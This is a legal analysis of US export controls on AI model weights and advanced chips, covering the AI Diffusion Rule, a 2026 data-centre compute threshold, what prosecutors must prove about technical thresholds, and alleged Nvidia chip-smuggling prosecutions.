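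BIS created only one licence exception for weights, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It let companies based in 19 listed destinations receive weights without a licence: the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments had taken measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served American and allied interests. A company using the exception could store the weights anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5, provided the facility met three paragraphs of the security guidelines that BIS wrote for approved data centres. The facility itself did not need BIS approval.

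An exporter who could not use AIA had to apply for a licence, and BIS described its policy for reviewing applications in three different ways. One passage of the preamble applies a presumption of denial to every application for model weights. A later passage makes the presumption depend on the destination, and the regulation makes it depend on where the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

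| Recipient's headquarters | Where the weights would go | Later passage of the preamble | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed destination | Listed destination | Presumption of approval | No presumption stated |
| Listed destination | Anywhere else | Presumption of denial | No presumption stated |
| Anywhere else | Listed destination | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Anywhere else | Anywhere else | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

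The regulation should prevail over both passages. Weights would then have no formal presumption of approval, although BIS evidently meant to favour companies from listed destinations.

### Weights sent to Ireland and to an Emirati host

Suppose an American laboratory had copied the weights of a 4E091 model to its own servers in Ireland to give European customers faster answers. The copy would have been an export because the file left the United States, even though the laboratory kept ownership and control. The laboratory could have used AIA, since it was based in a listed destination and the weights were not going to Macau or a country in Country Group D:5.

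The security conditions also applied in listed countries, although the preamble could suggest otherwise. The regulation's general authorisation for listed destinations covers chips and related technology, but weights appear only in a separate paragraph, which sets the security conditions for storing them. The Irish servers would therefore have had to meet these conditions from 15 January 2026, eight months after the main compliance date. If they did not, the laboratory would have needed a licence to send the weights to its own building.

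The result would have been different if the laboratory had sent the weights to a hosting company headquartered in the United Arab Emirates, to run the model for customers in the Gulf. The UAE is not in Country Group D:5, but it is also not one of the 19 listed destinations, so AIA would have been unavailable. BIS would have reviewed a licence application with a presumption of denial, however good the host's security was. An American cloud company with a data centre in Abu Dhabi could have received the same weights under AIA if the data centre met the conditions.

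The Emirati company might have tried to receive the weights through a subsidiary in Dublin. AIA covers a company if it "or" its ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed destination, so on a literal reading the subsidiary would have qualified. According to the preamble, AIA cannot be used for any company whose ultimate parent is based elsewhere. That is almost certainly what BIS intended, but a defendant could still have pointed to the literal text.

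The laboratory could more simply have served its Gulf customers through an API from Ireland. The customers could have used the model, perhaps with a slight delay, without any weights going to the UAE.

### Models trained abroad

BIS extended the control to many foreign models through a new foreign direct product rule, § 734.9(l). Such rules usually deal with factories, but this one treated a data centre as a plant, its chips and servers as major components, and model weights as the product. Weights produced outside the United States that met the definition of 4E091 were subject to the EAR if the plant that produced them, or a major component of it, was itself subject to the EAR and classified under the entries for advanced chips and servers. The rule applied to all destinations.

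For example, a French company that trained a closed model in France with 1.5 × 10^26 operations on H100s would have needed a licence from BIS to send the weights to a company in Brazil. BIS would have refused the application by default, even though no American had taken part in the training or the sale. A transfer to another French company would also have needed a licence unless the recipient's storage met the AIA conditions. BIS justified this by arguing that a stolen model is equally dangerous wherever it was trained, and that many foreign developers relied on chips made with American technology.

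The synthetic data note could have widened this reach. A fairly small model trained abroad could have crossed the compute threshold because a closed American model had generated part of its training data. The foreign model would then have become subject to American law, even though its developer didn't know how much compute to add for that data.

Coverage also depended on the chips used. The H20 falls outside 3A090, so weights trained abroad entirely on H20s were not subject to the EAR under § 734.9(l). This was true even if the training run used as many operations as the French company's, which was covered. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, however, a run of 10^26 operations would take a very large cluster, about 195,000 H20s running for 100 days.

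Once the rule applied, weights stayed controlled even after further training on uncontrolled equipment. A company could not take weights trained on H100s, fine-tune them on older chips and claim that the result was the product of a different plant. For licence review, the rule mistakenly refers to the policy for chips, whose national quotas are measured in TPP and make no sense for weights. The preamble confirms that the policy for 4E091 applied instead.

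### A cloud provider trains for a foreign-owned customer

Many developers rent the chips they train on. BIS added red flag 28 to its "Know Your Customer" guidance to address the companies that rent out these chips. A red flag is a warning sign that obliges a business to ask questions, but it does not by itself create a licence requirement.

The warning sign was a request for help training a 4E091 model from a customer that was headquartered outside the 19 listed destinations, or whose ultimate parent was. BIS saw a substantial risk that such a customer would later export the weights without a licence, and that the provider would have aided and abetted the violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

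If an American cloud company trains a model in Virginia for the US subsidiary of a Chinese company, the training is not an export. Giving the subsidiary the finished weights in Virginia isn't one either, because a transfer between two American companies there crosses no border and involves no foreign person. If the subsidiary then sends the weights to its parent in Beijing, that is an export to a Country Group D:5 country, for which AIA was unavailable and BIS presumed it would deny a license.

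The subsidiary could also have exported the weights without sending them abroad, by releasing them to a Chinese citizen on its staff in Virginia. It is uncertain whether the exemption for employees applied. The exemption covered staff of companies with their own headquarters "or" their ultimate parent's in a listed destination, and the subsidiary's own headquarters are in the United States. AIA has the same ambiguity, and reading the "or" literally would have defeated much of the purpose of red flag 28.

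The preamble discusses red flag 28 only in relation to American cloud companies and the US subsidiaries of foreign firms. But the text of the red flag covers any customer with a parent company outside the listed destinations, wherever the customer is, and does not require the provider to be in the United States.

A provider might not have known that the warning applied to it. It could count the chip-hours it sold, but the threshold was measured in operations, and a customer could split its training evenly between two providers, so that each saw a run well below 10^26 operations. A customer that brought synthetic data from a closed model could exceed the threshold even if all the computing it bought from cloud providers fell below it.

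Cloud companies abroad faced a firmer restriction. Anyone who received advanced chips under AIA had to certify that, without BIS's agreement, it would not rent them to customers based outside the listed destinations for training 4E091 models. A provider in Japan with such chips would therefore have needed permission for work that a provider in Virginia could do after asking the right questions. So the AI Diffusion Rule restricted some training runs through conditions on chips.

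### Training for military and weapons uses

On 13 May 2025, the day the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a policy statement on the use of advanced chips to train AI models. It created no new prohibition. It explained when existing controls on end uses could require a licence for training on behalf of companies based in Macau or Country Group D:5, and it covered three situations:

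- Someone exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them for such training.
- A provider that already has the chips begins to use them for such training, which can count as an in-country transfer.
- A US person, meaning roughly an American citizen, resident or company, supports such training, for example by working on it under a contract.

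In each case the person must also know that the model is for a weapon of mass destruction or for a military-intelligence end use or user. Because the statement has no compute threshold, it could require a licence for helping to train a small model for designing nerve agents and would not require one for a very large commercial chatbot.

That left a wide gap for commercial training. BIS had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. As Wiley's alert explains, a data centre in a third country could therefore rent chips to customers in places where shipping the same chips would need a licence. For example, a Chinese company could train on H100s in Malaysia without importing them.

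### The data-centre control of November 2026

BIS narrowed the gap with § 744.24, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, gives the aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get round restrictions on chips. It also discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. (The phrase "super intelligence" has no technical meaning here. An executive order substituted it for "artificial intelligence" in official documents.)

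The section requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips and servers if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies based in Macau or Country Group D:5. A company counts as based there if its ultimate parent is. The requirement covers both direct and indirect access, including access through a broker. BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more favourable to applicants than the presumption of denial it had set for most exports of weights.

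Morrison Foerster explain that chips spread over several buildings count together toward the threshold if they are in "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s at one site and 400 at another. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is about 12.7 million, and the operator's supplier needs a licence for chips it knows will serve this purpose. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to such customers from the rest.

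The rules also cover later changes of use. A data centre in Malaysia might buy 2,000 H100s for local banks and, two years later, rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The operator needs a licence because the chips' end use has changed, even though they have not moved. This applies even if the operator bought them second-hand and had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made system does not remove the licence requirement, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

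Data centres that provided this much computing before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk future export restrictions. BIS also made assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions significant but contestable. The dispute matters because operators had BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014 to rely on.

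The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model, and their TPP does not show which they are doing, so an operator relying on the exception has to know what its customer is running.

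BIS separately added a licence requirement for sending the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. The requirement applies regardless of who will use the chips, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions.

The American cloud company in the earlier example appears to be outside § 744.24. BIS describes the control as applying to overseas data centres, and chips that stay in Virginia are not exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The same rule removed 4E091, so the Chinese company's subsidiary no longer needs a licence under that entry to send the weights to Beijing. The controls on military and weapons uses still apply, and the government can still impose a licence requirement by letter.

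### How much computing the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 H100s

At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, so they would need about ten and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. Training in 8-bit numbers could halve that time. About 334 of Nvidia's faster B200 chips are enough to cross the threshold.

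The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single company in most countries outside Country Group D:5 receive chips with 26,900,000 of total processing performance (TPP) a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS said that quantity was well below what the most advanced models needed. The new threshold is less than half as high, which makes sense if BIS wants to restrict more than the largest training runs. Kimi K2's pretraining, at about 3 × 10^24 operations, would take 758 H100s about four months.

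TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. Renting 7,580 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold tenfold but yields about 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Renting 700 for a year stays below it and yields about 8.7 × 10^24, nearly five times as many.

A limit on capacity is more practical than a limit on finished weights. It applies before the model exists, when a refusal can still prevent the training, and the operator can calculate the total from its inventory and the chips' data sheets. Nobody has to reconstruct a training run, trace synthetic data or estimate what it would take to reproduce the best open model. It can still be hard to establish who ultimately owns the customer and what it is doing with the chips when the company hides behind intermediaries, but banks and exporters have long experience of investigating ownership.

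The limit covers useful and dangerous work alike, though case-by-case review can partly correct for this. A developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators and use them for separate experiments or to generate synthetic data. Training one large model across all of them would be slow, and networking the sites closely enough to do it well might make them linked data centres.

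A capacity limit also does not protect an already trained model. A model with 10^12 parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up about 1,000 gigabytes and fits in the memory of two servers with eight H100s each. Someone who stole the weights could run the model on 16 rented chips, about 2 per cent of the capacity threshold.

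## What prosecutors must prove about a technical threshold

If someone exports a controlled item without the required licence, the government can impose a civil penalty, prosecute, or do both under ECRA's *Penalties* section, 50 U.S.C. § 4819. The section makes it unlawful to violate the EAR, to attempt or conspire to violate them, or to cause a violation. It also lists ten specific acts, including helping someone else break the rules, dealing in an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, lying to officials, and failing to keep required records.

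The civil penalty for each violation is up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The maximum usually rises with inflation each year, according to the University of Rochester's guidance for staff. BIS can also revoke the offender's licences and bar them from exporting. The offender is entitled to notice and a hearing, but BIS has to prove intent only if the particular rule requires it.

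The criminal penalty applies to anyone who "willfully" commits one of the unlawful acts, attempts or conspires to commit it, or aids and abets it. The maximum is a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. A convicted person also forfeits the exported item, the proceeds and any property used in the crime. A company's civil fine could be much larger than its criminal one. If a laboratory sold a copy of its weights for $50 million without a licence, the civil maximum would be $100 million.

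To convict someone of an unlicensed export, the prosecution has to prove roughly four things:

1. The defendant exported, reexported or transferred the item.
2. The item needed a licence for that destination and recipient on that date.
3. Nobody had obtained the licence.
4. The defendant acted wilfully.

The technical threshold matters mainly to whether the item needed a licence. Under 4E091, prosecutors would have had to show that the file held the parameters of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations and that neither exclusion note applied. For a model trained abroad, they would also have had to show which chips it was trained on, because American jurisdiction depended on that.

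No court is known to have applied these elements to model weights. The most useful precedents on technical classifications come from cases under three other statutes: the Arms Export Control Act, which covers munitions; the Export Administration Act of 1979; and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which presidents used to keep the EAR in force after the 1979 act expired. Decisions under IEEPA are probably the best guide to ECRA because IEEPA's criminal provision, like ECRA's, punishes those who "willfully" commit or conspire to commit a violation.

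### Proving that the item is controlled

In 2007, Doli Pulungan tried to buy 100 Leupold rifle scopes in the United States and send them to Indonesia through Saudi Arabia. The munitions list covered rifle scopes "manufactured to military specifications". The State Department had told the manufacturer in 2003 that this model met the description, but it never published the decision. At trial, an official testified to the department's conclusion but refused to say what the specifications were.

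The trial judge accepted this, ruling that the reason for listing the scope was no more relevant to guilt than the reasons for banning cocaine are to a drug dealer's defence (Crabb 2008). She later told the jury that the scope was covered as a matter of law. The jury convicted Pulungan, who received a 48-month sentence.

Pulungan's lawyers argued the opposite on appeal, comparing the case to a drug prosecution, where the government has to prove that the powder is cocaine and not sugar. In *United States v. Pulungan*, Easterbrook (2009) agreed for the Seventh Circuit that the government had to prove the scope's status and could not just assert it. A designation that officials keep undisclosed until a criminal trial would amount to secret law. The court reversed the conviction on a different ground, finding the evidence of what Pulungan knew too weak.

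The First Circuit faced a similar problem four years later. Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei ran Chitron, which bought electronic parts in the United States and sold them in China. Two of their convictions, under the Arms Export Control Act, were for exporting phase shifters, small chips that adjust the timing of radio waves. The munitions list covered parts "specifically designed or modified" for certain military electronics, unless they were in normal commercial use.

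Government officials had disagreed about the phase shifters. In 2002 the Commerce Department classified them as civilian items with military uses. In 2003 a Defense Department committee told the manufacturer that they belonged on the munitions list, but it did not publish this view. Chitron exported them in June 2006. The State Department made a formal determination about one model 18 months later and certified the other only as the trial approached. The trial judge told the jurors not to question these determinations.

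In *United States v. Wu*, Lynch (2013) threw out two convictions. The government cannot decide after an export that the item was controlled and then keep that question from the jury. The jury must apply the regulations in force on the day of the export.

Wu and Wei also exported converters, which translate between digital and analogue signals. These were on the Commerce Control List, so prosecutors charged violations of the EAR under IEEPA. The entry covered converters rated to operate from −55 to 125 degrees Celsius, and anyone could compare that range with the manufacturer's ordering information. The judge's instructions about the converters may have contained the same mistake. Lynch upheld the convictions anyway because the defendants had not disputed the specifications, so a properly instructed jury would have reached the same verdict.

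In a case about 4E091, a BIS official could explain the rule to the jury but could not settle the number of training operations by testifying that BIS had classified the model after the export. If the defence disputed the number and the judge told the jury to accept BIS's answer, an appeals court could hardly treat that instruction as harmless. A classification that BIS gave the laboratory before the export would be better evidence, but Easterbrook's reasoning suggests that it would not bind the jury either if BIS had not published it.

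### Deciding what the words mean

The jury decides the facts about an item, but the judge decides what the regulation means. A case about a machine for pressing materials shows how much can depend on the judge's interpretation.

In 1985 Walter Lachman, Maurice Subilia and their companies agreed to sell the Indian government a hot isostatic press, which squeezes material evenly from all sides and can make carbon suitable for missile parts. The control list covered presses with a chamber at least 5 inches across. The contract was for an 18-inch press, but in 1987 the parties changed the order to a 4.9-inch press, 2 per cent under the limit. The government never charged anyone with exporting the smaller press.

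The charges concerned the control panel of the 4.9-inch press. The entry also covered controls "specially designed" for the larger presses. The panel could operate five heating zones, although the press had only two, and the defendants had ordered a switch that could turn off the other three. In 1991, three years after the export, their engineers connected the panel to a larger press from Switzerland.

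In *United States v. Lachman*, the defendants argued that "specially designed" meant designed exclusively for a controlled press. Dictionary definitions allowed both that reading and a broader one. Dyk (2004), writing for the First Circuit, chose the broader reading, under which the phrase covers a panel that someone intentionally created for use with a controlled press and that can run one, even if it also runs smaller presses. The case arose under the 1979 act, whose purpose was to protect national security. The narrower reading would have undermined that purpose, because exporters could have escaped the control by giving each product a second, permitted use.

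The defendants had evidence that Commerce officials had understood the phrase narrowly. The court considered this irrelevant to the phrase's meaning because the officials had expressed their views in private or informally at industry seminars. It reinstated the convictions and sent the case back for a decision on whether to hold a new trial. Export Law Blog later reported that Lachman and Subilia were wearing ankle bracelets and that one of their companies had lost its export privileges.

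The Ninth Circuit also read a technical entry in the light of its purpose. Yi-Chi Shih, a researcher at UCLA, used an associate's company to order microwave chips from the American manufacturer Cree. Colleagues at a Chinese company had designed them. The EAR controlled such chips if they were "rated for operation" within certain limits:

| Frequency | Average output power | Fractional bandwidth |
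|---|---|---|
| Above 6.8 and up to 16 GHz | More than 1 watt | More than 10 per cent |
| Above 16 and up to 31.8 GHz | More than 0.8 watts | More than 10 per cent |

The chips in *United States v. Shih* were shipped to China in early 2014 before anyone had tested them. The jury convicted Shih, but the trial judge acquitted him of the export offence after engineers testified that "rated" means tested. Hurwitz (2023) restored the verdict, reasoning that "rated" ordinarily means designed and that the trial judge's reading would let an exporter run reliable simulations, ship a controlled chip untested, and test it abroad. In this case, tests in China confirmed the simulation results.

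A chip's rating depends on its design, so simulations made before manufacture can help to prove the rating. 4E091 requires a different kind of proof, because a model was "trained utilizing" 10^26 operations only if the training took place. A laboratory's plan to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations would be good evidence of the eventual total, but the prosecution would also have to show that the laboratory carried out the plan.

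### What the defendant has to know

Many rules in the EAR apply only to someone with "knowledge" of a fact, such as how a customer will use a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that the fact exists or will occur. The Bureau can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog, explains that the definition has been in the EAR since 1996 and is aimed at people who deliberately avoid finding out.

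*Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2006), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the agency's 2004 proposal to change this definition by replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" and adding a test based on what a reasonable person would know. BIS kept the older wording. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (2025), a lawyer predicted that BIS would rely more on the "high probability" standard in future penalty cases and said that the standard "isn't scientific".

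Knowledge in this sense concerns only the facts, while wilfulness also concerns what the defendant understood about the law. In the leading case on wilfulness, Sillasse Bryan used other people to buy pistols for him in Ohio, promised to file off the serial numbers, and resold the guns on street corners in Brooklyn. The prosecution had no evidence that he knew federal law required gun dealers to have a licence.

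The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Bryan v. United States* (Stevens, 1998), holding that to act wilfully, a defendant must know that the conduct is unlawful but need not know which law forbids it. The court distinguished some tax and currency offences, for which the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew of the specific legal duty, because those laws are highly technical and could catch people doing apparently innocent things. The Ninth Circuit's *Willfully*, a set of notes for judges on jury instructions, shows that the word's meaning still varies from statute to statute.

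Exporting model weights is arguably closer to the tax cases than to selling pistols without serial numbers, because sending a file to a foreign colleague is ordinary work. Courts in export cases have often required proof of more than a general sense of wrongdoing. Hurwitz, relying on an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, wrote that the government must prove the defendant knew that the export required a licence. The judge at Lachman's trial gave the jury a similar instruction and told it that a good-faith mistake was a defence. Neither side challenged that instruction on appeal.

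None of these decisions requires the defendant to know the ECCN. If a compliance officer had said that the weights needed a licence, the defendant would not necessarily have to know the operation count either. Without such a warning, a defendant probably could not know that a licence was necessary unless they knew at least roughly how much compute the training had used.

It is less clear whether knowing about some other illegality would be enough. Pulungan lied to his business associates about the scopes and offered $1,000 each when shops charged $700. He thought he was breaking an arms embargo on Indonesia that the United States had in fact lifted two years earlier. The government conceded that it had to prove he knew the scopes required a licence, and Easterbrook held that his belief in a non-existent embargo did not prove this. Someone who steals weights and sends them abroad knows that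 theft is illegal. A prosecutor might argue from Stevens's opinion that this knowledge is enough, but it would not be under Easterbrook's approach, so a theft charge would be safer.

### An engineer and two estimates

Suppose 4E091 is in force and the government is enforcing it. An engineer at an American laboratory copies a closed model's weights to a Brazilian company's server without a licence, and no exclusion or exception applies. The government's expert estimates that training took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, while the defence's expert estimates 0.95 × 10^26.

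The jury would have to decide only whether the prosecution had proved beyond reasonable doubt that the training compute was at least 10^26 operations. Jurors who found both experts equally believable would have to acquit, even though the average of the two estimates, 1.025 × 10^26, is over the threshold.

The precision of the government's estimate could matter as much as its size. If the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the probability that the true number is at least 10^26 is about 82 per cent. With a standard deviation of 3 per cent, it is about 99.9 per cent. Courts do not define reasonable doubt as a percentage, but an 18 per cent chance that the item was not controlled looks like a reasonable doubt.

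The experts might disagree because the training logs are missing. If both work from a bill for 60 million hours on H100 chips, the chips could have performed at most about 2.14 × 10^26 operations. The government's expert then assumes that the chips ran at 51.5 per cent of their peak speed, and the defence's expert assumes 44.5 per cent. The total reaches the threshold at 46.8 per cent. Records of the training speed or the number of tokens processed could largely settle the disagreement, as could an internal message in which the laboratory's staff reported the total.

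The experts might instead agree on every fact. Perhaps the difference of 1.5 × 10^25 is a week of training that the laboratory discarded before resuming from an earlier checkpoint. The judge would then have to decide whether discarded operations count. The experts could explain what happened during that week, but under Hurwitz's opinion the judge could not use their testimony to establish what BIS's definition legally means.

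Prosecutors would also need evidence of the engineer's state of mind. In Wu's case, suppliers had warned in their documents that the phase shifters were subject to export controls, and Wu had told staff to avoid giving suppliers information about customers. When a manager raised the export laws, Wu replied, "I'm not afraid to go to jail. Are you?" Comparable evidence against the engineer might include export-control training, a warning from the laboratory's lawyers, a renamed file or a false destination.

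An engineer who had calculated 0.95 × 10^26 and honestly relied on it would not be guilty, even if the jury accepted the government's figure. One who suspected that the total was over the threshold and avoided looking at the logs could have "knowledge" under the EAR, but might not have acted wilfully. Lynch left open whether deliberate blindness was enough under the Arms Export Control Act and noted that appeals courts had interpreted wilfulness differently.

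The operation count would matter less if the engineer had planned the transfer with someone else. Lynch held that people can be guilty of conspiring to export controlled items even if the items turn out not to be controlled, just as they can be guilty of conspiring to sell heroin that turns out to be lactose. That ruling concerned the general federal conspiracy statute, but ECRA also punishes wilful conspiracy, with the same maximum sentence as a completed export.

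| Has the prosecution proved at least 10^26? | What did the engineer believe? | Unlicensed export | Conspiracy, if both people shared the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The weights needed a licence | Guilty | Guilty |
| Yes | They did not | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| No | The weights needed a licence | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
| No | They did not | Not guilty | Not guilty |

An engineer acting alone could not be guilty of conspiracy, so prosecutors might charge attempt instead. The outcome would be uncertain, because Pulungan was charged with attempt and Easterbrook still wrote that the government had to prove the scopes were export-controlled.

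BIS could also seek a civil penalty, which normally requires showing only that a violation was more likely than not. An 82 per cent probability would therefore be enough to penalise an engineer whom a jury had acquitted.

### Vagueness and lenity

The engineer's lawyers could also challenge the rule itself. A criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

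A vagueness challenge to the 10^26 threshold would probably fail. Lynch, quoting the Supreme Court, explained that a rule is vague if nobody can tell which fact the government has to prove, not merely because that fact is hard to prove. The legal minimum of 18 inches for a shotgun's barrel is not vague just because two police officers may disagree about whether a barrel is shorter than that. A disagreement between two experts about how efficiently some chips ran is much the same. The comparison is imperfect because the barrel can be measured again, but the operations cannot be recounted from the weights.

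Courts have given other reasons for rejecting vagueness claims in export cases. The wilfulness requirement protects people who make honest mistakes. Businesses can consult lawyers and ask the government for a classification before they export. Lynch also stressed that Wu and Wei ran a multimillion-dollar company that sought military customers. An employee with no role in export compliance could fairly argue that the last two reasons apply less to them, but they would still be protected if they made an honest mistake.

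A challenge would be more likely to succeed if the case depended on Note 2, which excludes less capable closed models, because BIS never named the benchmarks that exclusion relied on. If no agency had published an opinion, the defence could argue that the entry did not identify the fact in dispute.

The defence could also use contradictory statements by BIS, because Dyk accepted that a defendant may lack fair notice if an agency publishes conflicting interpretations of its own rule. If the engineer had sent the weights to a Brazilian company's Irish subsidiary, for example, the defence could cite the conflict between the regulation and the preamble over whether such subsidiaries could use the AIA exception. A court might well decide that the government could not punish someone for following the regulation's text.

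Dyk refused to apply lenity in Lachman's case because the statute's purpose made its meaning clear, and wrote that lenity applies only when a court would otherwise have to guess. The same reasoning would probably defeat the argument that a quantized copy no longer contains "parameters". The defence has a stronger argument about the discarded week of training because BIS's text supports either answer, though a court could again prefer the reading that makes evasion harder.

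## What the AI chip prosecutions have turned on

There are no known charges over 4E091, so the closest evidence comes from prosecutions over AI chips and the servers that contain them. The four main cases have eleven individual defendants. In each case, prosecutors say that the goods needed a licence for China and that nobody had one. Most of their other allegations concern the goods' real destination and how the defendants hid it.

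The claims in an indictment or criminal complaint are allegations until a defendant admits them or a court finds them proven. According to official and press accounts, two of the eleven defendants have pleaded guilty, Alan Hao Hsu in Texas and Ting-Wei Sun in New York.

### Shell buyers and false labels

*U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), a Department of Justice press release, describes four arrests that November. Prosecutors allege that two of the defendants, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, used their company, Janford Realtor, LLC, of Tampa, Florida, to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal, according to the release. Brian Raymond allegedly supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama. The fourth defendant, Jing Chen,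 was in the United States on a student visa.

The indictment covers four shipments. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Prosecutors don't give a total value for the hardware, but they say the group received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China to pay for the scheme.

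To show intent, prosecutors allege that all four knew they needed licences, never applied for one, and lied about the destination. Fortune (2025) reports that the indictment describes Raymond as the chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's chips. This may help the prosecutors, because someone in that trade would struggle to claim ignorance of the controls. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* adds that Ho tried in May to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty". Perhaps he wanted a front that looked more like a buyer of AI chips, but the name change proves little by itself. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) still described the case as allegations.

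Prosecutors announced the Texas investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, in December 2025. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty on 10 October. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The chips went to China, Hong Kong and other destinations.

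US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei told reporters that Hao Global was a shell company with almost no assets, and that Hsu paid for the chips with more than $50 million in transfers tied to China. KEDT (2025) reported that he called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Hsu's shipping papers described the goods as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

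Two other men in the Texas case, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty and faced a jury trial in Houston, according to The Wire China. Gong owned a technology company in New York. The complaint against him alleges that intermediaries bought Nvidia chips by claiming the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with the name SANDKYAN, a company that does not exist, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

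Yuan ran a Virginia company owned by a large IT business in Beijing. Prosecutors say he recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips on behalf of a Hong Kong logistics firm and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. He also allegedly discussed what story to tell after the authorities detained some equipment.

The alleged use of a false brand name suggests that someone expected trouble if an official saw the real one, but it does not show which law they had in mind. The alleged instruction to keep quiet about China comes closer to showing knowledge that the export needed a licence, which Hurwitz required in Shih's case, because the destination created the licence requirement.

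Ganjei announced the Texas case on the day President Trump said the United States would allow sales of H200s to China. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s, as The Wire China pointed out. The timing was awkward for prosecutors, but it did not give the defendants a legal defence, because a more generous policy on licence applications does not excuse exporting without applying. The press release was also imprecise in describing exports of these chips to China as "strictly prohibited". The law required a licence, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

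### Servers sold through Southeast Asia

Super Micro Computer, a California company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Sun, an outside broker. The indictment does not charge or name the company. Super Micro acknowledged the connection, and its chief executive said the three men had deceived the company, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

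The alleged scheme depended on a company in Southeast Asia, identified only as Company-1, that posed as the final customer for servers containing B200, H100 and H200 chips. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, many of the servers went from American assembly plants to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

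When prosecutors announced the charges, they said at least $510 million worth of servers had gone to China, all within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Press reports often describe the case as a $2.5 billion diversion, but that figure is what Company-1 paid for servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors did not say how much of the rest went to China.

Super Micro's compliance staff grew suspicious as the orders increased, put holds on shipments and began audits. According to Nonpro Archive, prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and that he helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it bought. The defendants also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an audit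 in August 2025, but prosecutors say the real ones had already gone to China.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent its own inspectors. Surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and another broker preparing the dummies for the visit by loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

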